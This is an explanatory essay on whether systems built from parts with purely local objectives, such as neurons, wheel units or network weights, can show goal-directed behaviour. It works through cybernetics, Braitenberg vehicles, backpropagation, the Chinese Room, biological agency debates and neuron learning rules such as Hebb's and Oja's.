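# Can goal-directed behaviour arise from parts that pursue only local objectives?

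## What do goal-directed behaviour and local objectives mean?

Many systems that pursue goals in the world are made of parts that do not. A person looks for food, avoids traffic and finishes a letter, while a neuron in that person's brain receives signals from other cells and either fires or does not. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have long asked how goal-directed behaviour can arise from such parts. The question also applies to artificial neural networks, whose units respond only to the numbers they receive and which may have been trained on only one narrow task.

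The problem came up on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, in a discussion of Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*. Constantin expected AI systems with agency to be more than ten years off, partly because she doubted that current methods would give them adequate models of the world. One commenter replied that specialised models are more like pieces of a brain than like brains, and that people can connect such pieces. The commenter added that "our individual neurons don't optimise for world-referenced goals either" and that a neuron's goal is just to fire when its inputs stimulate it in a certain way. Someone else wrote that networks of sensory neurons apparently minimise prediction error, the gap between the signal they predict and the signal that arrives, and that these networks combine into an agent though they are obviously not agents themselves.

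The remark is plausible, but it combines several claims. The commenter asserts that a whole can have a goal that its parts lack. A reader may also infer that when every part does well by its own narrow standard, something improves for the whole, and that this improvement is in the outside world and not merely in a signal inside the system. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Distinguishing them requires care about what "goal" and "local" mean.

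### Purpose as a pattern in behaviour

The modern discussion starts with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It set out to define purpose using only what an object does to its surroundings and what they do to it, leaving aside its internal structure. It called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose in building it. A gun does not either, because anyone can fire it at random.

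The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its distance from the goal controls its behaviour, and signals from the goal hold back any output that would carry it too far. Such feedback can still fail, as in a machine Rosenblueth and colleagues describe that steers by the light of a moving target. The light turns the machine back when it overshoots, but if the correction also overshoots, the swings grow and the machine misses. They thought this strikingly similar to the movements of patients with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

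Later philosophers of biology defined goal-directed behaviour by two properties, persistence and plasticity, which the 1943 paper does not mention by name. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives Ernest Nagel's 1977 definitions. Plasticity means that a system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps to the goal when something outside disturbs it, because something inside compensates. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of its blood at about 90 per cent. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, traces the two properties to work by Russell in 1945 and Sommerhoff in 1950, and defines them slightly differently. In Fulda's version, persistence is holding a course through a disturbance, and plasticity is changing course to allow for it. On either version, goal-directed behaviour reaches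 the same end from different starting points and recovers when disturbed.

Fulda also suggests checking for goal-directed behaviour by asking what would have happened in different circumstances. A cheetah chasing a gazelle, for example, would turn left if the gazelle jumped left and keep straight if the gazelle ran straight on. The cheetah's behaviour depends on what its goal requires in the circumstances, and an experimenter can vary those circumstances to see how the behaviour changes.

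An old difficulty for behavioural definitions of goal-directedness is that they seem to include a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns if nudged. The bottom is an attractor, a state towards which a system's dynamics carry it from nearby states, but hardly anyone wants to say that the marble has a goal. Nagel added a further condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude such cases. Rosenblueth and colleagues could probably have excluded the marble sooner, since they reserved purpose for objects that supply the energy for their own movement. Okasha also objects that behaviour alone does not settle which of several outcomes is the goal, and that feedback from a goal cannot explain why a salmon swims for a home stream that has dried up. He concludes that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour have arguably failed.

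That verdict seems fair if the behavioural definition is meant to explain what a goal ultimately is. But the definition still describes what needs explaining, which is how a collection of parts can reach the same end from many starting points. That question is real whatever we call the end. The marble is then a useful zero point on the scale, because it recovers only from pushes that leave it in the bowl, and in only one way.

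### Behaving as if, and representing

Okasha thinks the most promising repair is to consider a system's internal workings. A system can produce goal-directed behaviour by having an inner state that represents the end, comparing that state with current conditions, and acting on the difference. The setting on a thermostat's dial is about the simplest example of such a state. Such representation need not be conscious, and some animal behaviour does seem to work this way.

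Much behaviour that looks planned does not come from a plan. Portia spiders, for example, take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to survey the ground before setting off. Experiments that Okasha describes found that the spider follows a rule of thumb, in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its field of view determines which way it moves at each moment.

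Researchers on animal minds often reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that comes from a representation. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for this, which Okasha discusses. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive to it. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. In the second, the animal must also adjust when the experimenter makes the reward depend on a different action. Okasha considers this second requirement too strict for goal-directedness as such. It is close to requiring a world model, meaning internal structure from which the effects of actions on the environment can be predicted. An insect flying to a lamp is goal-directed in Nagel's sense but acts only on instinct in Dickinson's. Nagel's wider sense suits a question about neurons and networks, provided that nobody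 assumes, without further evidence, that behaviour which meets it also meets Dickinson's.

A goal is world-referenced if its fulfilment depends on the state of the environment, and not only on a signal inside the system. Finding food therefore counts, but keeping a "fed" signal switched on doesn't. Goals also differ in origin. Fulda distinguishes the goals of missiles and thermostats, which come from a designer, from those of organisms, which in his view the organisms determine for themselves.

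### What "local" covers

A component is a part of a system with its own inputs, state and outputs, such as a neuron, a subnetwork or a separate model. A composite system consists of components, the connections between them, and the body through which they act, if there is one. Three separate things about a component can be local.

- **Local information** is the set of signals that physically reach the component.
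- A **local objective** is a quantity that depends only on the component's own inputs, state and outputs. A global objective depends on the state of the whole system or on its results in the environment.
- A **local learning rule** changes a connection using only signals available at that connection.

People tend to assume that these go together, so that a part which sees only its neighbours can serve only itself. The way engineers train neural networks shows otherwise. The strength of each connection is a number, its weight, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a single score for the output of the entire network. Suppose a weight $w$ carries the output $a$ of one unit into another unit, whose total input is $z$. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of that weight on the loss $L$ is

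$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, a .$$

The first factor is an error signal, which later units can compute and send back. The second factor, $a$, is already present at the connection.

For example, in a network with two weights, an input of 2 passes through a weight of 3 to give 6 at a middle unit, which passes through a weight of 0.5 to give a final output of 3. The correct output is 5. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is 2, and the error signal at the output is 3 − 5 = −2. Sent back through the weight of 0.5, the signal becomes −1 at the middle unit. The gradient is −1 × 2 = −2 for the first weight and −2 × 6 = −12 for the second. Moving each weight by a hundredth of its gradient in the opposite direction changes the weights to 3.02 and 0.62, which raises the output to about 3.74 and lowers the loss to about 0.79.

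The first weight's update used only two numbers, the input of 2 and the error signal of −1 passed back to it. The weight received neither the correct answer, 5, nor the loss, yet the update served to lower the loss, which is a global objective. The −1 supplies credit assignment, a measure of how much that component contributed to the result of the whole. Gradient descent is a local learning rule only in a system with a channel that delivers this error signal to each connection. Whether brains have such a channel is an empirical question that the chain rule does not resolve. By contrast, a unit that adjusts its incoming weights to hold its own average output at a fixed level has both a local rule and a local objective.

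### A vehicle with two sensors and two wheels

In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of very simple machines, two of which clearly show how a whole can differ from its parts. Each has two light sensors at the front, two wheels with a motor each, and a wire from each sensor to one motor. In Vehicle 2a each wire runs to the motor on its own side, while in Vehicle 2b the wires cross.

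A lamp is ahead and to the left, 40 cm from the left sensor and 50 cm from the right. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so the left and right readings are in the ratio 25 to 16, and we can take them to be 25 and 16. The unit that drives each wheel has one local objective, to match its speed $v$ to the signal $s$ on its wire. It adjusts $v$ until the mismatch $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-s)^2$ is zero. A signal of 1 means a speed of 1 cm per second. The vehicle's forward speed is the average of the two wheel speeds, and its rate of turn is their difference divided by the 20 cm between the wheels.

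| | Uncrossed wires (2a) | Crossed wires (2b) |
|---|---|---|
| Left wheel: signal and speed | 25 | 16 |
| Right wheel: signal and speed | 16 | 25 |
| Mismatch in each wheel unit | 0 | 0 |
| Forward speed | 20.5 cm/s | 20.5 cm/s |
| Turn | 26° per second to the right, away from the lamp | 26° per second to the left, towards the lamp |

With crossed wires, the right wheel runs faster and swings the vehicle towards the light. As the vehicle gets nearer, both sensor readings rise and it speeds up. The University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles* notes that it eventually runs into the lamp. With uncrossed wires, the same readings turn the vehicle away. The four wheel units in the two vehicles all follow the same rule and satisfy it perfectly, so an engineer could not tell from a single unit which vehicle it came from. Whether a vehicle approaches or avoids the light depends only on how its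 parts are wired together and on its body, which turns a difference in wheel speed into a change of direction.

Braitenberg teasingly called Vehicle 2a a coward and Vehicle 2b aggressive. He predicted that people watching such machines would use psychological language, even though "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves" (quoted in University of Sussex teaching notes).

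The crossed vehicle shows plasticity. *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3* (Rañó, 2012) describes how the heading $\theta$ of a vehicle at a given spot changes. If $\theta_0$ is the direction in which the light grows fastest, the rate of turn is proportional to $\sin(\theta_0-\theta)$ for crossed wires and to $-\sin(\theta_0-\theta)$ for uncrossed ones. Both expressions are zero when the vehicle faces straight towards the light and when it faces straight away. With crossed wires, the heading towards the light is the attractor, and the slightest deviation from the opposite heading grows until the vehicle has turned round. With uncrossed wires, the attractor is the heading away from the light.

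A simulation shows a local objective being met long before the outcome occurs. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, built a version of the crossed vehicle with four internal variables, one for each sensor and one for each wheel. The model minimises a single quantity, a weighted sum of squared mismatches over the whole vehicle, and each variable lowers it using only its own reading and the variable it is linked to. They ran ten vehicles from random positions and headings. In the run whose mismatch they plotted, the sum reached its minimum after about 0.05 seconds and the vehicle reached the light after about 2 seconds, so there was nothing left to minimise for almost the whole journey. The model contains no target brightness, and when Baltieri and Buckley uncrossed the links, the mismatch again fell to its minimum as soon as wheels and sensors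 agreed, but the vehicle drove away from the light. The local updates therefore reduce a quantity that belongs to the whole system but is unrelated to where the light is.

If the lamp moves to the right, the crossed vehicle turns right, and if the vehicle is knocked off course, it comes back. It therefore passes Fulda's what-if check, but only within a narrow range of conditions. Rañó shows that the crossed vehicle has no resting point at the light. If it can drive over the lamp, it does so at high speed and keeps going. Rañó also found, in *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources* (2012), that even a single point of light can produce complex and unexpected paths. Vehicles of this family also get stuck in corners, which the University of Sussex notes call their Achilles heel. A wall with the lamp visible over the top would stop the crossed vehicle,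 because it would have to turn away from the light to get around the wall, and its wiring would turn it back.

Damage is a worse problem for the vehicle. If tape covers half of the left sensor, the sensor reads 12.5 instead of 25. The right wheel then runs at 12.5 and the left at 16, so the vehicle veers away from the lamp. Both wheel units still have zero mismatch, and nothing in the machine signals an error. To recover, the vehicle would need a component that responds to whether the lamp is getting closer, and a way for that response to change the wiring.

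## Can a system have a goal that none of its parts has?

The LessWrong comment about neurons is a compressed version of an old argument:

1. People have goals, such as finishing a letter.
2. People are made of neurons.
3. No neuron has the goal of finishing a letter.
4. So a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has.

Hardly anyone denies that people have goals. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticise the habit of attributing agency to living things in general, but they exempt humans, who can invent new goals and report them to an investigator.

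People are made of cells, not just neurons. They also have muscles, bones and blood, and a brain could not finish a letter without the rest of the body. A muscle cell, like a neuron, does not have the goal of finishing the letter. A list of a person's cells is still incomplete because it leaves out how they connect, and the same cells in a heap would not write anything.

One way to test whether a neuron has the goal of finishing the letter is to consider what happens when the pen runs dry. The writer looks for another pen, or gives up on paper and types. No single neuron compensates in this way. Each keeps responding to its inputs, and the recovery depends on a great many neurons, as well as the writer's body and surroundings. Some neurons may be indispensable to the letter, but that doesn't give them the goal of finishing it, just as a torpedo's fuel line is indispensable to hitting a ship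 but doesn't have that goal. The argument requires only that neurons lack this particular goal, so it would still work if they had goals of their own, such as staying alive.

The argument also has to limit what counts as a part. A person minus one toe is a part of that person and would still finish the letter, so the conclusion has to be about parts of a chosen size, here single cells. With that restriction the argument is sound, but it shows only that some wholes made of cells have a goal that no single cell has. Others, such as a liver, don't have a goal like finishing a letter.

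### From goalless parts to a goalless whole

A machine doesn't necessarily lack goals just because each of its parts does, although people often make this inference. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky mocked it in *The Society of Mind* (1986) with a proof that no box can hold a mouse. A single board can't contain a mouse, because the mouse can walk away from it, so six boards nailed together into a box supposedly can't either. The proof fails because each board blocks one direction and the six together block them all.

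Goal-directedness depends on how a system's parts are arranged, just as a box's ability to contain things depends on how its boards are arranged. Some other properties pass directly from the parts to the whole. If every board is wooden, so is the box. If we considered only the wheel units of Braitenberg's two vehicles, we would have to conclude that both vehicles have the same goal, or that neither has one, though one approaches the lamp and the other flees it.

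None of this gives a goal to any particular machine. Six boards in a pile hold no mice.

### Minds made of mindless agents

Another mistake is to assume that a system can have a goal only if one of its parts has it first. If a person sees because a little viewer in the head watches an inner screen, then that viewer needs a smaller viewer in its own head, and so on for ever. Philosophers call the little viewer a homunculus and the problem the homunculus regress.

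Minsky's book describes the mind as a large society of simple, mindless processes that he called agents. He had begun work on the theory in the early 1970s with Seymour Papert, and he credited much of it to their attempt to make a computer stack children's blocks with a camera and a robotic arm. One agent, Builder, makes towers by switching on other agents, which start a tower, add blocks to it and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on others in turn, to find a block, pick it up and put it down. Builder seems from the outside to know how to make a tower, but it works only through agents switching one another on and off. In a child's mind, Builder also competes with other agents, including Wrecker, which knocks towers down. What the child does next depends on this contest, which no single agent oversees.

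In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this kind of design as a general answer to the regress. A homunculus fails as an explanation only if it has all the talents it was brought in to explain. Replacing it with a committee of less intelligent homunculi, each with a narrower job, is progress, and the theorist can then replace each member with a committee that is less intelligent still. Eventually the members only have to remember whether to answer yes or no, and a machine can do that. For the letter, the levels might run from choosing the next sentence, to finding candidate words, to recognising one letter shape, to a cell that fires when its summed input passes a threshold, which chemistry can explain without assuming any intelligence.

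William Lycan developed the idea in *Consciousness* (1987). He argued that nature has more than two levels, not just a "software" level of purposes and a "hardware" level of mere stuff. A cell is hardware to the circuit it belongs to, but it is also an organised system whose parts do jobs for it. On this view, purposes fade out gradually at lower levels. Whether "the neuron's goal is to fire" is a figure of speech would then be a matter of degree.

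The reply works only if someone actually carries out the decomposition without hiding a hard problem inside one of the parts. In Minsky's example, the agent that finds a block has to solve the whole problem of vision, which is hardly simpler than stacking. John Searle raised a deeper objection in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argued that even the simplest homunculus in a computer handles zeros and ones, and that a voltage counts as a zero only because somebody interprets it that way. The objection has some force against computer programs but seems weak against neurons, whose membranes let ions through whether or not anyone interprets them. It leaves open whether goals also depend on an observer.

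### The Chinese Room

Searle is better known for a 1980 thought experiment about a whole whose parts lack understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room. People pass in written questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in an English rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. The rules are good enough that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, since a computer does only what the man does. *The Embodied Hijack*, a paper on why people see agency in AI, treats this as the standard argument that skill with symbols doesn't amount to understanding them.

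The systems reply to Searle is that the man is only one component of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. If anything understands Chinese, it is that whole system, just as a person understands English although none of their neurons does. Searle found it absurd that a man plus some bits of paper could understand what the man alone could not. He also argued that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either, because it would be only a part of him.

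This also relies on a principle about parts and wholes. The philosopher Jack Copeland has pointed out that Searle must assume that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can. That is false in general. Few people can tell one strain of influenza from another, but their immune systems often can. Searle's stronger point is the contrast between the two languages in the man's head. The man knows what the word "hamburger" refers to, but all he knows about the Chinese symbols is which shapes follow which. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, but it gives no reason to think that the system knows what a hamburger is.

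Searle later described a chess version, which is closer to the question of goals. The slips now encode positions on a board, the rulebook is a strong chess program, and the man has never heard of chess. The room wins from many different openings and recovers after unexpected moves, so winning is its goal on the behavioural definition. The man's goal is to follow the book. Questioning him about chess would reveal nothing about the room's goal, just as examining a wheel unit would reveal nothing about the lamp. The same is true if he memorises the book, since he will then win games without knowing that he is playing any. A goal would then be at work inside a man who doesn't have it, which is odd but not contradictory.

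The systems reply applies more easily to goals than to understanding, because behaviour can show whether a system keeps reaching the same end but not whether it understands. Searle's worry still applies if having a goal, in a stricter sense, requires an inner state that represents the end. It is an open question whether anything in the room represents checkmate or the rules merely lead there, just as it is an open question whether anything in the original room represents a hamburger.

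### Only whole animals

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think much of this discussion starts from a mistake. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which is to attribute to a part what applies only to the whole. Neuroscientists write that the brain believes, decides or interprets, when only the whole animal can do these things. The charge goes back to Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or what behaves like one, can see, hear or be conscious. Bennett and Hacker consider "my brain believes it is raining" senseless rather than false, much as it makes no sense to ask what a chess club weighs.

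Dennett replied in a published debate, *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). He agreed that full beliefs and pains belong to people rather than to parts of their brains, a distinction he had drawn himself in 1969. But he argued that scientists attribute a weaker sort of belief or decision to parts of the brain, and learn things by doing so. In his view, we find out whether it is useful to apply a word to a brain region or a chess computer by trying it, and a philosopher's sense of correct English cannot rule it out in advance.

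Dennett seems right about the science. Even if Bennett and Hacker were right about the words, the answer to this section's question would be "yes" only because people apply the word "goal" to whole animals and not to their parts, which would not explain how cells produce goals. Bennett and Hacker's charge is fair, though, when someone moves from the thin sense to the full one, for example by inferring from "the neuron's goal is to fire" that the neuron has some stake in the outcome.

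Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give a similar warning without appealing to grammar. They imagine moving an entity elsewhere in its normal environment and ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. A human gene moved at random within the nucleus generally would not get copied. A heart would have to be carefully reconnected to blood vessels. Most organisms would pass the test, as would a beehive if moved whole. Many cells would too, but the long motor neurons of large vertebrates cannot reproduce or survive for long on their own. Bourrat and Barron argue that if an entity can persist only in one particular place in a larger system, any goal probably belongs to the larger system. They still allow biologists to say, as shorthand, that the heart is for pumping blood.

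Something that passes their test is only a candidate for having goals, and the only goals they consider are survival and reproduction. A target-seeking torpedo would fail the test. That is not a fault in a test for biologists, but it means that self-maintenance cannot fully explain how systems seek things in the world.

### When the whole does better by its parts

These arguments treat having a goal as more or less all or nothing. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) instead asks whether an organism is more of an agent than its cells are, and he wants a computable answer.

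Watson begins with a ball that rolls down a slope and stops in the first dip, even if there is a deeper valley beyond the next ridge, because it would have to go uphill to get there. He takes the mark of goal-directed behaviour to be accepting a loss now, in a specific direction, for a larger gain later. Momentum gives a ball a limited form of this ability. A ball that has been rolling one way for some time can clear a small bump, and if the ground generally falls in that direction, it ends up lower. Random jolts would not count, because they carry no information about where the low ground is.

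To say that lower is better for the ball, we need a standard, and Watson takes his from the parts. He imagines many balls on many slopes, linked so that one sometimes can't go down without pushing another up. Physicists call the resulting stalemate frustration. Whatever the parts' goals are, one arrangement of the whole can satisfy more of them than another. For Watson, the whole has more agency than its parts if their organisation lets them do what they normally do, but better than they otherwise could.

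In a small example, units A, B, C and D can each be up or down, and they change one at a time. Each unit's local objective is to match the units it is linked to, with stronger links counting for more. The A–B and C–D links have strength 3, and the A–C and B–D links have strength 1. If A and B are up while C and D are down, only the two strong links are satisfied, for a score of 6 out of a possible 8. Switching C to match A would gain 1 but lose 3, so C does not change. The same is true of every other unit, so the system is stuck at 6.

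If we now strengthen the A–C link from 1 to 4 and let C move next, C switches to up because A's pull outweighs D's. The score, still calculated with the original strengths, falls from 6 to 4. D then has both neighbours up, so it switches too, and the score rises to 8. If A had moved first, the system would have reached 8 with every unit down. Each unit followed the same rule as before and none looked ahead, but the system went through a worse state to reach a better one, as measured by the units' original objectives.

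Here the 4 came from outside, so a system without a designer would have to get it some other way. Watson cites simulations in which networks find such changes by themselves, through a local learning rule. He also argues that the resulting organisation belongs to the whole in a strong sense, and supports this with a very small neural network that has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, sit between the inputs and the output, and they can divide the work in several ways.

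| Inputs A, B | Correct output | First network: h1, h2 | Second network: h1, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first network's output unit responds if either hidden unit is on, and the second's responds only if both are. Both networks always give the right answer, so we can't tell what h1 does just from knowing that a network has solved the task. Watson notes that h1 could be computing any of the eight functions that depend on both inputs. During training, what each hidden unit comes to do depends on what the other is coming to do. Which functions they learn also matters, because the two networks in his illustration disagree over half the range when given inputs between 0 and 1.

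Watson concludes that the behaviour depends on the history of the whole system and "nothing but the system". This goes too far, because an ordinary computer can reproduce the final network exactly from the starting weights of all the units, the training examples and the learning rule. But h1 can't be explained by itself, which is enough for his main point.

His measure also misses some goal-directed behaviour. Crossing the wires in Braitenberg's vehicle makes it seek the light but relieves no frustration, since the wheel units have zero mismatch whether or not the wires are crossed. A whole can therefore pursue something in the world without serving its parts any better. The four linked units, by contrast, serve one another better, but their success is unrelated to anything outside them.

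### Does agency explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne, who name Watson among the writers they criticise, reject the claim that all organisms, down to bacteria, have a capacity for goal-directed self-determination that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that such a capacity would explain nothing further, because mechanisms explain how a bacterium finds food and selection explains why it has those mechanisms. In their view, goals in any further sense require a mind that can represent them, which few species have.

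They reject persistence and plasticity as marks of a goal. Like the marble in the bowl, multicellular organisms progress towards the same end, death, from many starting points and despite disturbances, but death is not their goal. They also reject the idea that the whole organism causes what its parts do. An experimenter can change a yeast cell's temperature or remove one of its proteins, but can't alter the whole cell while leaving every part of it alone, so no experiment could separate the effect of the whole from the effects of the parts. Larger scales do influence smaller ones. For example, the voltage across a neuron's membrane opens and closes the protein channels in it. But biologists study that as one more mechanism, and calling the voltage an agent adds nothing.

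They also don't accept that even the simplest parts have a small degree of agency. Birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but it doesn't help to say that those dinosaurs could fly a little.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He argues that agency is a phenomenon, not a rival explanation. Nobody asks what photosynthesis explains that light absorption and electron transfer don't, because "photosynthesis" is the name for what those processes jointly do. He adds that natural selection explains less than it appears to. It accounts for foxes chasing hares, but it doesn't predict whether a particular fox will give chase on a given day or which way the hare will turn, and whatever either animal does, someone can call it adaptive afterwards.

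Ball is right about the fox, but in his reply he accepts much of what DiFrisco and Gawne wanted. They also think goal-directed behaviour needs explaining, and he agrees that mechanisms will explain it and that some advocates of agency have claimed too much. The remaining dispute is whether a general theory of agency would be worth having. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work is one of their main targets, told Quanta Magazine for *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that her view involves only physical processes and can be tested. Okasha was more sceptical, remarking that "agency" is very often just a fancy synonym for plasticity. The same essay concedes that no proper theory of agency exists yet.

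The critique is difficult to apply to Watson, since he assumes that a mechanistic account of the whole is available. His comparison is also testable, unlike an appeal to "the agency of the organism", because anyone can calculate the score of the four linked units before and after the change. But the link strengths and the matching rule fully explain why the score rose, so saying that the system has gained agency names the result without explaining it any further.

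DiFrisco and Gawne ended with a challenge to show what the idea of agency can do for research that existing explanations can't do better. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) propose a similar standard for talk of goals. They count it a success if treating a system as goal-directed leads experimenters to capabilities they had not already found, and they don't think supplying a mechanism after the results are in is enough. By that standard, researchers have to show that talk of goals is useful separately for each kind of system, whether that is a bacterium, a culture of neurons or an artificial network.

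## What does a single neuron optimise?

The LessWrong commenter's neuron, whose only goal is to fire when stimulated, closely resembles the oldest mathematical model of a neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't. In their model, it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses, the junctions through which other cells stimulate it, are active at almost the same moment. A single active inhibitory synapse stops it from firing. The neuron's past activity doesn't affect its threshold, and the network's connections never change.

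A unit with a fixed threshold and fixed connections follows a rule but optimises nothing. Suppose it has three inputs and a threshold of two. If two of the inputs die, it never fires again, because it can't lower its threshold or grow a new connection. If firing were its goal, we would expect it to try to recover. Counting rule-following as its goal would mean that a doorbell has a goal too, since a doorbell also always follows its rule.

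McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change, but they showed that a theorist can replace a network that learns with a fictitious one that has fixed connections and behaves the same way. They warned that this equivalence does not explain learning, which they took to be a lasting change in the original network. An objective for a single neuron is easier to find in how its connections change than in how it fires.

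### How a learning rule can imply an objective

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. In the simplest mathematical version, a unit has inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$, and its output $y$ is the weighted sum of the inputs. Each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, x_i\, y ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. This is a local learning rule, but taken together the changes are the steepest way to increase $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, half the square of the unit's output. A unit that follows Hebb's rule therefore does have something like strong firing as an objective, but nothing stops its weights from growing for ever.

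The mathematician Erkki Oja supplied a limit. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, supposed that a neuron's synapses compete for something scarce, such as receptor molecules. After each Hebbian step all the weights shrink in proportion, so that their squares add up to 1 again. Before the shrinking, the squares add up to about $1 + 2\eta y^2$, so the list of weights is too long by a factor of about $1 + \eta y^2$. Dividing by that factor is nearly the same as subtracting $\eta y^2 w$, which gives Oja's rule:

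$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\,(x - y\,w) ,$$

with $x$ and $w$ now standing for the full lists of inputs and weights. Exact shrinking would require every synapse to receive the values of all the others. Under Oja's rule, each synapse needs only its own input, its own strength and the unit's output.

For example, suppose a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1, and receives inputs of 2 and 1. Its output $y$ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Then $y\,w$ is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from the inputs leaves (0.8, −0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by 0.1 × 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.16, −0.12).

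| | First weight | Second weight | Output for the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| After one step of Hebb's rule | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| After one step of Oja's rule | 0.76 | 0.68 | 2.2 |

Hebb's rule strengthens both weights. Oja's rule strengthens the first and weakens the second, because the first input was larger than one would expect from the unit's weights. If the same inputs were repeated ten times, the output would reach about 115 under Hebb's rule but settle near 2.24 under Oja's, which is the largest output those inputs can produce when the squared weights sum to 1.

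With varied inputs, the weights settle on the direction in which the inputs vary most, which statisticians call the first principal component. Suppose that the inputs average zero and have a variance of 5 along the direction (2, 1) and a variance of 1 at right angles to it. On average, the Hebbian part of the rule makes the weights' component along (2, 1) grow five times as fast, relative to its size, as the component at right angles. The subtracted part shrinks both components by the same proportion, so the weights turn towards (2, 1). With the starting weights above, the component at right angles is half as large as the one along (2, 1). After a hundred inputs at a learning rate of 0.01, it is about a hundredth as large. Oja proved that the weights settle in this way from almost any starting point, provided that one direction has more variance than all others.

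A model neuron that follows Oja's rule ends up maximising the variance of its own output, within a fixed limit on its overall synaptic strength. This objective is local, and nothing in the neuron computes it. Oja started from competition between synapses and found the objective afterwards by analysing the rule. The objective correctly describes the rule's result, but it is not an additional cause of what the synapses do.

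This objective is also not obviously useful to an animal. If one input comes from a faulty sensor that fluctuates wildly, the unit will mostly learn to track that input.

### Neurons that predict

Many theorists propose that sensory neurons pick out whatever in their inputs helps to predict later inputs, since a flickering signal can vary a great deal without indicating anything about what comes next. In *Neuronal Temporal Filters as Normal Mode Extractors*, Golkar, Berman and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this idea for a neuron with one fluctuating input. They treat the last few values of the input as a single state and break its changes into patterns that evolve independently of one another. Each pattern is easy to predict, and they propose that the neuron learns to follow the leading one through its temporal filter, the set of weights it gives to inputs of different ages.

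Experimenters can test the theory by measuring how a neuron's filter changes with the noise in its input. According to the theory, the best filter for noisy input has a single hump, which averages recent values. As the input becomes cleaner, the best filter swings between positive and negative, with more swings as the noise falls. Golkar and colleagues report that the filters of recorded neurons change with noise in a similar way.

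Pughe-Sanford, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons as Detectors of Coherent Sets in Sensory Dynamics*, propose a simpler objective for the neuron. In their example, a state moves randomly in a landscape with two valleys. If it is in the left valley now, it will probably still be there a moment later, so one bit of information, left or right, predicts a good deal. They propose that a neuron learns to divide its inputs in this way and signals which side the current input is on. Some neurons would group inputs that lead to similar futures, and others would group inputs that come from similar pasts. They match these two kinds of neuron to known pairs of cell types, such as the lagged and non-lagged cells in the part of the thalamus that relays vision.

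Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that networks of sensory neurons minimise prediction error, which is one theory among several. In the predictive coding models that the commenter probably had in mind, neurons signal the error itself, while in Pughe-Sanford and colleagues' model they signal which side the input falls on. In both theories, the neuron receives inputs but cannot act on them to make them more predictable.

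### Neurons that act on their inputs

In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, the American researcher A. Harry Klopf (1972) proposed that neurons seek a maximum instead of a steady state. He called this theory "heterostatic", in contrast to homeostatic. *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983) quotes the preface to his later book on the theory, which postulates that neurons "seek" excitation and "avoid" inhibition, within limits that normally prevent epilepsy.

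Klopf's neuron resembles the commenter's, but his claim is much stronger. The commenter's neuron fires when something stimulates it, whereas Klopf's changes its behaviour to be stimulated more often, so it has to respond to the consequences of its own firing. His idea later influenced work on neurons trained by a reward signal broadcast to all of them.

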